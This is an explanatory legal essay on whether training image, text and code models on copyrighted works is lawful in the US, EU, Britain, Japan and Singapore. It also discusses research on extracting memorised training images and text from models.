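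Judging a model under realistic conditions helps the developer of an image generator less than the developer of a chatbot, because many people ask image generators for characters by name, but few ask chatbots to recite newspaper articles.

### Lost licence fees

The fourth factor covers harm to the market for a work, including markets the owner has not yet entered. Counting the studio's lost fee for training on its poster as harm would be circular, because the developer owed that fee only if it needed permission, which is the question the court is trying to decide. If lost fees counted, every unlicensed use would harm the owner, and the fourth factor would always count against fair use. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected lost training fees as harm, and Chhabria did so expressly to avoid this circularity.

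Lost licence fees can sometimes count as harm to a copyright owner. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles although publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Stein, counted the lost fees as harm to the publishers. It limited such claims to markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, so an owner can't establish harm just by naming a price for a licence.

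The Copyright Alliance says a market for training licences already exists. Its brief lists agreements including those of The New York Times with Amazon, Axel Springer with OpenAI, and Universal Music with Stability AI. Sag answers that copyright owners have no right to control the market for a transformative use, that many of these deals pay for access or avoid a lawsuit, and that nobody could license content on the scale of the whole internet.

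Some of the deals on the Alliance's list fit Sag's description. The agreement between the image library Getty and the search company Perplexity, for instance, is about showing pictures in search results. Sag's point about scale is much stronger for holiday photographs on personal websites, whose owners nobody could find, than for organised collections. A developer can license hundreds of millions of stock pictures from one company, as Adobe's Firefly shows.

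In *Ross*, Bibas counted a potential market for "data to train legal AIs" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *AI training copyright infringement and fair use*). That market was easier to imagine than most, since Thomson Reuters had used its own headnotes to train a Westlaw search tool. Bibas had also found that Ross's use was not transformative, so Sag's first answer did not apply. The argument over licence fees therefore often depends on the first factor. Judges tend to disregard the fees if training is transformative, but otherwise an existing licence market is strong evidence of harm.

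### Market dilution

A model can produce a thousand pictures of robots in the time an illustrator takes to draw one. If buyers choose the generated pictures, the illustrator loses income even if none of them resembles her work. This harm, called dilution, differs from the sales lost to copies that courts have long counted, because the sales go to works that would be lawful if a person had made them.

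Alsup dismissed the idea by comparing it to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" creates competition, according to the business news site PYMNTS. He saw no reason to treat an increase in lawful works as harm, because copyright exists to encourage new works. Chhabria thought the comparison ignored scale, because no student can write thousands of books a day.

The statute can be read to support either view. Congress told courts to consider the effect of "the use" on the potential market for or value of "the copyrighted work". Supporters of the dilution theory point out that Congress did not limit this effect to sales lost to copies. Sag stresses that the statute refers to the effect on one work at a time. He argues that flooding the market is a collective harm, which individual rights are poorly suited to address. His brief also cites a 2026 paper by Zheng Dai and David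 Gifford, who found that the outputs of diffusion models often can't be attributed to particular training works.

Copyright owners have serious difficulty proving causation. If a developer removed one illustrator's pictures from a training set of a billion, the model would compete with her just as effectively, so it is hard to say that copying her pictures caused her loss. Owners can respond with a rule from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), in which the Supreme Court told judges to ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. If every developer could copy every illustrator's work, the combined effect might be large. Owners would still need evidence that generated pictures, rather than another cause, reduced illustrators' sales.

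No appeals court has decided whether dilution counts as market harm. *Ross* is of little help to copyright owners because it involved ordinary substitution, with customers leaving Westlaw for another research service. Sag himself accepts that a narrower harm, which he calls "indirect expressive substitution", may count in some cases. So far, one trial judge and the Copyright Office support the dilution theory, though the judge ruled against the authors.

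### The Copyright Office and the Justice Department

Two parts of the US government have taken different positions on training. The Copyright Office concluded in its May 2025 report that some training would be fair use and some would not. It considered training for research or analysis that doesn't reproduce the works in outputs the easiest to defend. It considered commercial training on large numbers of works to produce competing content the hardest, especially when the developer obtained the works illegally. The office accepted lost licence fees as a possible harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It also accepted dilution of the market for the original works as a possible harm, though it acknowledged that this theory was new.

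In 2026 the Justice Department told Judge Stein that developers shouldn't face sweeping liability for training generative models on copyrighted texts, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Ross then cited the statement to the Third Circuit. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The judges ruled against Ross.

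Neither the Copyright Office's report nor the Justice Department's statement binds courts. The report is more useful to a judge because it analyzes each fair use factor and distinguishes between kinds of training. The statement mainly shows that the current administration wants developers to win, which could matter if a case reaches the Supreme Court, where the government often gives its view.

### Image and code models

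No US court appears to have decided whether training an image or code model is fair use. *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by artists against several image companies, could produce the first such ruling for images. In January 2026, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expected the parties to file motions later that year that could decide the case. The main suit over code, against GitHub, is about missing notices and licence terms. It doesn't include an ordinary infringement claim, so it won't settle whether training on code is fair use.

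The developer of a general image generator would start its fair use argument from the two California rulings. It could argue that its software learned from the robot poster what robots, scarves and posters look like, and that people use the finished model for everything from birthday cards to building designs. That argument is much weaker if the developer trains a model further on one studio's films so that it can draw the studio's characters. The Copyright Office described a very similar use, training an image model on an animated series to generate its characters, as unlikely to be transformative.

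The remaining factors are less favourable to image developers than to Anthropic or Meta. Pictures are creative works. An image generator that draws the orange robot on request also shows the public protected expression, whereas the plaintiffs in *Bartz* made no claim about outputs and those in *Kadrey* could show only 50 words. The film studios' suit against Midjourney relies heavily on such pictures. A studio that sells posters and toys could argue, without relying on the dilution theory, that generated pictures of its robot directly replace its own products.

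An illustrator who draws ordinary robots for stock libraries would have a harder case, because the model doesn't reproduce her work and she owns no famous character. She would need to prove market dilution or a lost licence fee. Both arguments are stronger for stock pictures than for books, because generated pictures serve the same customers as stock pictures and stock libraries already sell training licences. The most convincing evidence would probably be library records showing that sales fell fastest for the subjects that image generators draw well.

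Developers of code models have the strongest position, partly because software is functional, which helps them on the second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court found that Google had made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Oracle's code in its Android phone system, partly because programmers needed those lines to use skills they already had. But Google wrote its own version of the rest of the code, and the Copyright Alliance argues that the case doesn't cover AI training.

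Developers also cite two Ninth Circuit cases, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, in which companies copied whole programs to find out how they worked and then wrote compatible products. Third Circuit judges doubted that these cases helped Ross, according to MLex. Judge Emil Bove noted that the cases involved reverse engineering, while Ross already had the court opinions and could have trained on those. The same objection would apply to a developer that trained a code model on restricted code when it had enough openly licensed code to use instead.

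Market harm is also harder to show for most public code. The programmer who wrote the date function gives it away, so she loses no sales or licence fees when a model trains on it. She does lose the credit her licence requires, but judges have little guidance on how to weigh that under the fourth factor. A company that sells its source code would have a better claim, especially against a developer that trained on the code to build a rival product, which would closely resemble *Ross*.

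## Training exceptions in Europe, Britain and Asia

A US developer that relies on fair use copies the works first and may wait years for a judge to weigh the four factors. Most other countries instead have statutory exceptions, which permit copying for a stated purpose under stated conditions. A court checks whether the developer met each condition and usually doesn't ask whether the training was transformative. Developers can predict the result more easily, but missing one condition can make the copying unlawful.

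The exceptions that matter most for training cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material. Britain adopted one in 2014, Japan adopted its current version in 2018, and the EU and Singapore adopted theirs in 2019 and 2021. Image generators became popular only in 2022, so lawyers still argue about whether these rules fit software that produces new pictures.

### The EU's two exceptions

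The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining broadly, as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, quotes this definition in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). Article 3 permits mining for scientific research, and Article 4 permits it for any purpose. Each member state writes both exceptions into its own law.

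| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any text and data mining |
| Lawful access required | Yes | Yes |
| Owner can opt out | No | Yes |
| How long the copier may keep copies | As long as research needs them, including to check results | As long as the mining needs them |
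| Covers computer programs | No | Yes |

A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company that controls the organisation can't have preferential access to its results. The directive doesn't define scientific research, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more* notes that EU legislation offers little help in defining it. The missing definition matters for a non-profit lab that publishes papers but whose datasets mostly help companies.

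The last row of the table means that a university can't use Article 3 to train a code model on restrictively licensed code, so it has to rely on Article 4 and honour opt-outs like any company.

Lawful access includes subscriptions, open-access publications and pages that anyone can visit. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar's view is that it excludes both plainly illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, and material that a developer reached by bypassing technical protection. A European court that followed Szpunar would not need the American debate about whether piracy is a separate use, because the exception would not apply to pirated books. The film studio's robot poster is a harder case because anyone can visit the fan site that hosts it, but the fan had no permission to post it, and a crawler can't easily detect that.

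To opt out under Article 4, an owner must reserve mining rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner", which for online material means in a machine-readable form. The directive's preamble lists a website's terms and conditions as one example. Most terms and conditions are written in ordinary prose, so it was unclear whether a plain sentence was enough to opt out, and a German photographer's lawsuit tested this.

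### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke sells pictures through stock agencies. LAION, the non-profit group behind the image dataset LAION-5B, downloaded one of his photographs from an agency's website to check whether the image matched its caption. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the site's terms prohibited the use of "automated programs" for scraping or downloading. Kneschke argued that these terms were a valid opt-out and asked the court to order LAION to stop using his picture. According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*, LAION argued that the copy was only temporary, that the mining exceptions covered it, and that Kneschke had implicitly consented.

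The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. It held that LAION had copied the photograph but that Germany's version of Article 3 allowed this, and under Article 3 an opt-out has no effect. The judges added that a reservation in ordinary language might well count as machine-readable, since AI systems can now understand prose. This remark had little legal weight because they didn't need it to decide the case, but it encouraged many owners.

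The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It agreed that LAION could use the research exception, and it also found the opt-out invalid because it was not machine-readable (Westphal and Preiss, 2025, *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules*). The judges considered the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copy, and Kneschke had not shown that crawlers could interpret the opt-out sentence at that time. The same sentence might therefore be a valid opt-out against a crawler today. The court allowed a further appeal (heise online, *AI Training*), and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

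Both rulings concern one copy that LAION made while it was building a dataset. Radeisen and Suilmann point out in *Landmark Court Decision in the EU* that the 2024 court did not decide whether a developer may copy works during training itself. A commercial developer can't rely on LAION's research status, so if it downloads the pictures on LAION's list, it needs its own defence for those copies, normally Article 4.

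For such companies, the ruling on opt-outs written in ordinary language matters more than the ruling on research. Lee and colleagues found that most pictures from the largest domains in CommonPool come from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. If those terms are valid opt-outs, companies need a licence to use a large part of the usual training data in Europe. If only signals such as robots.txt count, they can still use most of it without one, because few sites use those signals.

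### Like Company v. Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU Court of Justice concerns a chatbot's summary of a news article. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, one of which reported in July 2023 that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article, and Gemini added details that were not in it, including the size of a pool (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Like Company sued under a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and made no claim under ordinary copyright.

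A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, held a hearing in March 2026, according to Google's lawyers at Hengeler Mueller. Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

The Advocate General advised the judges to reject the training questions as hypothetical. Nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still answered the questions, concluding that training involves copying protected works but that Article 4 generally permits it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He warned that some of these answers were provisional.

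Cornelißen reports that Szpunar thinks robots.txt can be a valid opt-out. Szpunar would also accept a reservation in a site's terms of use if current crawlers reliably understand it. This is compatible with the Hamburg appeal ruling, since both depend on what crawlers can read. The result could therefore change from year to year, and a plain-language ban that failed in 2021 might be valid in 2026.

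Some lawyers deny that generative training is text and data mining. They argue that mining extracts information about works, whereas an image generator learns from the artists' expression to produce competing pictures, and that the EU's legislators had no such product in mind in 2019. They also rely on the three-step test, a treaty rule that limits exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner. Szpunar considered the test and found no reason to read Article 4 more narrowly. The EU's AI Act supports his reading, because it requires developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if training fell outside that article.

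Szpunar was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. Anyone may repeat the facts in an article, but he thinks Google could infringe copyright if Gemini bypassed a paywall or similar barrier to fetch the article, or if an answer reproduced the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer needed the original.

The Court of Justice has begun its deliberations and does not have to follow him. If it does, it will reject the training questions without answering them, and European developers will still have no binding ruling on Article 4. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged the judges to be cautious because the facts in the referral were so unclear. A Munich court has already held, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, that the mining exception does not cover song lyrics that a model has memorised.

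### The AI Act's duties on training data

Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how the company will find and respect Article 4 opt-outs, including with state-of-the-art technology. The company must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements but not from these two duties. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, classify large text-to-image models as general-purpose, so the duties apply to most major image generators as well as chatbots.

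In the Commission's template for the summary, developers name large public datasets and describe the rest. For scraped material, a developer lists the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content it took from each, while smaller companies list fewer. An image library's domain would probably make the list, but an illustrator's small website probably would not, and even a listed owner wouldn't learn which pictures the developer used. Szpunar points owners to these summaries to check whether developers respected their opt-outs, but the summaries are too coarse for most individual artists to do so.

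The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

Copyright is territorial, so German law applies to copying in Germany and US law to copying in California. The AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the Act's preamble, this duty should apply wherever the training took place, so that developers gain no advantage from training under weaker rules. But a preamble only guides the interpretation of a law, and a developer could argue that the policy need not cover copying to which EU copyright law never applied. No court has yet settled the point.

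Companies and owners also disagree about which opt-out signals developers should have to read. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft plan to honour a common robots.txt signal against training, according to Cornelißen. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, published by a technology industry lobby, warns that the Commission could make AI development harder and more expensive by requiring ineffective mechanisms. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, calls the opt-out a balanced approach but wants standardised signals. He argues that no rule can maximise the benefits for both developers and owners, and that copyright in outputs would protect creators even if nobody could opt out of training. However, that protection would not help an illustrator against market dilution.

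### Britain's postponed reform

British law has a much narrower exception. Someone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014). A contract can't override this right. A company training a commercial model in Britain has no comparable exception and no general fair use defence, so it normally needs a licence.

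The government proposed to change this in December 2024. Its preferred option was an exception much like the one in Article 4, with an opt-out for copyright owners and more transparency from developers. The consultation drew 11,520 responses, according to *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026). Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's preference. People chose whether to respond, so these figures show how strongly creators objected but don't measure public opinion.

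Parliament required the UK government to produce a report as part of a compromise over transparency and AI companies' use of copyright works (Fairhurst, 2026, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*). In that report, published on 18 March 2026, the government dropped its preference for the opt-out model. It concluded that it needed more evidence (Newton, *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*). The economic assessment published with it, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only illustrates the likely costs and benefits.

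No replacement has followed. In August 2026 the government told petitioners it would study best practice on training-data transparency as part of a wider review. In October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, complained that the government had still not set out what regulation it intended. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked which minister was now responsible.

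British courts haven't ruled on commercial training either. Getty Images dropped the training claim from its suit against Stability AI during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. A developer can respond to the strict British rule by training elsewhere, which also gives British judges fewer chances to apply it.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan has one of the broadest exceptions. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone, including a company, use a work as far as necessary if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. Looking at a drawing for its content counts as enjoyment, but using software to extract statistics from millions of drawings does not, and the article names data analysis as an example of a permitted use. The exception has no opt-out and doesn't expressly require lawful access.

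The exception has two limits, which Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained in non-binding guidance in 2024:

- The developer must have no purpose of enjoyment alongside the analysis. If a company fine-tunes a model on one studio's films so that it reproduces the studio's characters, it intends users to enjoy that expression, and the exception doesn't apply. Learning a style alone doesn't have this effect.
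- The use must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. The agency's main example is a company that copies a database its owner sells for data analysis. A robots.txt block can matter here, if the facts suggest that the owner plans to sell the blocked material as such a database.

Like the fourth fair use factor, the second limit requires a judge to assess harm to a market. But the agency reads the limit narrowly and doesn't consider competition from works in a similar style enough to trigger it. The agency also discourages developers from knowingly collecting material from pirate sites.

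Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including for commercial use. The Act expressly covers using works as examples to improve a computer program, and gives the example of using images to train software to recognise images. The developer of an image generator would argue that its software also improves by example. A copyright owner could reply that generating images is different from recognising them, although the wording favours the developer.

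Singapore's exception has more conditions than Japan's. The developer must have lawful access to the work, so a developer who bypasses a paywall can't use the exception. Developers may not knowingly use infringing copies, and they may share their own copies only to let others verify results or to carry out joint research. Copyright owners can't override the exception by contract, so a ban on training in a website's terms has no effect. Singapore also has a fair use defence modelled on the American one, which a developer can raise if it doesn't meet one of the conditions.

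China's copyright statute has no exception for text and data mining, and its 2023 rules on generative AI services forbid developers from infringing intellectual property rights in training. Australia's government ruled out a mining exception in October 2025.

### One set of illustrations in four countries

Suppose an illustrator posts 300 drawings of robots on her own website. She adds a robots.txt file that refuses all AI training crawlers. A company later downloads the drawings anyway and trains a commercial image generator on them, along with millions of other pictures. The result depends on where the company does the copying:

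| Place of copying | Main rule | Effect of her opt-out | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Article 4 exception | Removes the exception | Unlawful without a licence |
| Britain | Exception for non-commercial research only | None, since the company needs a licence anyway | Unlawful without a licence |
| Japan | Article 30-4 | None by itself | Lawful |
| United States | Fair use | Not one of the four factors | Uncertain |

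Small changes in the facts can reverse these results. If a German university trained a research model on the same drawings, Article 3 would apply and her opt-out would have no effect. If she had written "no AI training" on her contact page instead of using robots.txt, the German result would depend on whether crawlers could reliably read that sentence when the company made its copy. In Japan, the company would lose the exception if it fine-tuned the model on her 300 drawings so that users could generate her robots.

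In the United States, the result depends mainly on evidence of market harm. Her opt-out might still help, for instance by showing that the company knew she objected, but it wouldn't decide the case.

A company that can choose where to train would avoid Germany and Britain. If it trained in Japan and then sold access to the model in Germany, German copyright law would not apply to the copying in Japan. The AI Act's preamble suggests that the company should still honour an illustrator's opt-out, but only the Commission can enforce that duty, and any fine would go to the EU. To claim damages in Germany, the illustrator would have to base her claim on something that happened there. She could rely on a generated picture that copies one of the robots she draws, or argue that the model itself contains copies of her drawings.

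## Whether a trained model contains copies

If a model trained in Japan contains copies of an illustrator's drawings, anyone who downloads it in Germany makes another copy there, and German law applies to that copy. Copyright owners in several countries have argued this about model weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

If a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on, copyright owners could also sue people who took no part in the training. A hobbyist who downloads Stable Diffusion, or a cloud company that hosts it, would hold a copy of any work the weights contain. Owners could also have more time to sue. In the US, they generally have three years from an infringement, so by 2026 it may be too late to sue over training done in 2022, but if the company still distributes the model, each download could be a new infringement.

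US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to make them, such as printing plates. A judge could apply this power to a model's weights, although no US court appears to have ordered a company to destroy a generative model for copyright infringement. The statute leaves the choice to the judge, and destroying a model that learned from millions of works because it memorised a hundred of them would be drastic. A judge might instead order the company to alter the weights so that they no longer produce the work, a method called concept erasure.

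Even if the weights contain copies, fair use may cover them. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the authors' books and still ruled that the training was fair use.

### Extracting pictures from Stable Diffusion

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports the founding experiment on image models. Lawyers usually cite the paper under the name of Nicholas Carlini, another co-author. The researchers tested a version of Stable Diffusion with 890 million weights, trained on 160 million pictures. They expected it to memorise mainly pictures that appeared many times in the training data, so they looked for near-duplicates using CLIP, the model that LAION used to check captions. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 500 times with the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures, generating 175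 million new pictures.

The same caption normally gives a different picture each time, because each run starts from different random static. The team therefore looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 results were nearly identical, a sign that the model was recalling one particular picture. They compared those results with the training pictures. If a and b are two pictures, each made up of d numbers between 0 and 1, the distance between them is:

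distance = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

The distance is 0 for identical pictures and 1 for the greatest possible difference. The team counted any distance up to 0.15 as a match. For comparison, a picture saved as a medium-quality JPEG is about 0.02 from the original.

The test found 94 matches, and manual inspection brought the total to 109. Of the extracted pictures, 58% were photographs of recognisable people, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About 35% had an explicit copyright notice that didn't allow free reuse.

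The researchers also tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights. For both models they tried unusual pictures as well as repeated ones, choosing those that CLIP placed furthest from their neighbours:

| Model | Pictures tested | Extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
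| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

The extraction rates for duplicated pictures (0.03% for Stable Diffusion and 2.3% for Imagen) aren't directly comparable, because the Imagen test used only the 1,000 most duplicated pictures. The three unusual pictures extracted from Imagen are more worrying for an artist who posts each drawing once, because each appeared only once in the training data and deduplication would not have helped.

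These counts leave out a lot because the team tested only a small part of the training data and counted only near-identical copies. For example, Stable Diffusion drew a recognisable Barack Obama, but the picture didn't count because it matched no single training photograph. A picture of the orange robot in a new pose wouldn't count either, although it might infringe copyright.

The counts also don't show how often ordinary users receive a copy. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction methods relied on extra help, such as the original captions or access to the training set. Few users have either, so the experiments are better evidence of what the weights contain than of what people see.

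### Later image and code models

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes a way to extract training images that takes far less computation than earlier ones. It relies on the images a model produces in a single round of noise removal. Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4.

Some of Webster's pictures came from systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Many were what he calls template verbatims, where the model reproduces most of a training picture but changes part of it. For instance, a shop might use one photograph of a phone case to show a hundred different patterns. A duplicate search may miss these pictures because the patterns differ, leaving the model to train on the same phone case a hundred times.

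Memorisation is much more common when someone trains an existing model further (fine-tunes it) on a small collection. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method that recovered about 20% of the fine-tuning pictures in most tests, including tests on models posted online. At that rate, the method would recover about 60 of the illustrator's 300 drawings from a model fine-tuned on them.

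Code models memorise files too. In a 2024 test, researchers at Delft University of Technology extracted 47% of a set of code samples from a version of CodeGen with 16 billion weights. They chose samples that already looked extractable, so the figure does not apply to code in general.

There is much less evidence about the image generators people use in 2026. Researchers can easily check whether an output matches a training image only if the training set is public, as LAION's list was. Google hasn't published Imagen's training set, so Nasr and colleagues couldn't print examples of the pictures they extracted from the model. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the field, still relies on Nasr and colleagues' experiments for the link between duplication and memorisation.

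A developer with a secret training set could test its own model by adding canaries, which are images made for the test, to the training data and measuring how strongly the model retained them. But *Responsible Diffusion* warns that this test may underestimate leakage in models that leak little.

### Why models memorise some works and not others

Repetition has the clearest effect on whether a model memorizes a picture. Most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion appeared at least 100 times in its training data, though this is partly because they chose to search for repeated pictures. A hundred copies is still less than one millionth of the data.

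Model size and training time also seem to matter. The researchers attributed Imagen's higher rates to its larger number of weights, longer training and smaller dataset. They also trained small models and tried to identify which pictures each had trained on. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share they could identify rose from 7% to nearly 100% as the models improved. Identifying a training picture is easier than reproducing it, but the result suggests that better models retain more about individual pictures.

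A distinctive caption also makes a picture easier to extract from a model. When the team typed the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion produced her Wikipedia portrait almost exactly, at a distance of 0.031. Few other pictures have her name in their captions. A caption such as "beach at sunset" accompanies thousands of different photographs, so it doesn't lead the model to reproduce any one of them.

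An average rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will copy a famous work. The 109 pictures are fewer than one in a million of the images in Stable Diffusion's training set, but the orange robot poster might appear on hundreds of fan sites, usually with the robot's name beside it, which would make copying more likely. The average is probably too high for a drawing that an artist posted once under the title "sketch 14".

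The share of a book that a model can reproduce can vary widely from one book to another. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and other researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on passages of 50 tokens. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, the model would reproduce the next passage at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, the figure was 0.13%.

### Statistics or a compressed file

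Developers say that weights contain only statistics. According to an expert report in the British case against Stability AI, diffusion models "learn the statistics of patterns" associated with the words in captions (quoted in Creative Bloq's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?*).

For most works, the model's size supports the developers' claim that it doesn't contain copies. The Stable Diffusion version that Nasr and colleagues tested had fewer than six weights per training picture, while a 512 by 512 pixel picture consists of 786,432 numbers. No compression method could fit all 160 million pictures into the model.

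A model can consist almost entirely of general patterns and still contain copies of a hundred photographs. At 50 kilobytes each, 109 compressed pictures would take up about 5.5 megabytes, or 0.3% of a file of nearly 2 gigabytes.

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) consider whether a model contains a copy of a given work, rather than whether it contains copies of all its training data or none. They define a work as memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They argue that the model is then a copy of that work under the US definition, which includes objects that need a machine to reproduce the work.

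Cooper and Grimmelmann also distinguish memorisation from extraction and regurgitation. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets a model to produce a copy of a work, and regurgitation is when a model produces one regardless of what the user wanted. In both cases the model memorised the work during training. When The New York Times showed that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the product. On Cooper and Grimmelmann's account, that reply doesn't show that the model's weights contain no copies of the articles, though it may be a good argument about how often readers get articles from ChatGPT.

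The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's claim by saying that a toothpick infringes too, because anyone who measures it precisely enough and translates the measurements in the right way can read today's front page from it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model, unlike a toothpick, encodes features of its training data.

Instructions for translating a toothpick into an article would have to contain the article. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", however, is only three words long and contains no information about the lighting or pose in her portrait, so those details must come from the model's weights. A longer prompt can supply more of the result. The New York Times used prompts of up to several paragraphs from its own articles, and only the text after the prompt is evidence of memorisation.

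Copyright owners prefer to compare weights with a JPEG file. A JPEG stores numbers that describe patterns of light and dark in small blocks of a photograph, rather than its pixels, and software turns those numbers back into something close to the original. Nobody doubts that a JPEG of a photograph is a copy of it. Unlike a JPEG, weights mix everything the model has learned, and the result varies with the random starting point. Neither difference matters under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition if someone can still get the picture back.

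A harder question is how reliably a model must reproduce a work to count as containing a copy of it. A code model assigns some probability to every possible program, so in theory it could produce anything a programmer has ever written. Suppose the date function from the earlier example is 300 tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the chance of producing the whole function in one attempt is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 0.9 per token, the chance is about 2 in 100 trillion.

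If the software always picks the most likely token, a common setting, both of those models would reproduce the function exactly. A definition of a copy that depends on random sampling would still treat the two models very differently. Cooper and Grimmelmann would treat them alike because they accept any means of reconstruction, but a judge could reasonably want evidence that the copy appears under settings people use.

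The US Copyright Office also focused on individual works in its May 2025 report, concluding that copying a model's weights can infringe a work's copyright if the model has retained substantial protected expression from that work. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on who should win the pending lawsuits.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The photo library Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging that Stability had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Getty abandoned most of its copyright case shortly before closing submissions in June 2025, according to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). It dropped the training claim, and it also dropped a claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

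The remaining copyright claim was about the weights, which people in Britain could download. British law forbids a business from importing or distributing an "infringing copy" if it knows or has reason to believe it is one. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion was not a copy of its photographs and didn't store any. It argued that this made no difference, because training the model in Britain would have involved unlawful copying. Stability replied that only a physical object can be an "article", and that an article without a copy in it can't be an infringing copy (Wiggin, 2025).

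On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Stability's first argument but accepted its second. Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* quotes her finding that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works. On her reading, copying works to train a model may infringe copyright, but a model that contains no copies of those works is not itself an infringing copy.

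Getty came close to winning, and the result depended on the meaning of "infringing copy." Paul Weiss notes that the judge accepted that Stability had used Getty's pictures in training, probably in the US, and that downloading the weights in Britain counted as importing them. She also found that Stability would have had reason to know if the model was an infringing copy, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermark appeared.

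The ruling in Getty Images v Stability AI is weak evidence about whether models memorise images, because Getty had conceded that Stable Diffusion doesn't store copies of its training images. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" had already reported recovering 109 training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. A claimant who owned the copyright in one of those images could argue that the model does contain a copy.

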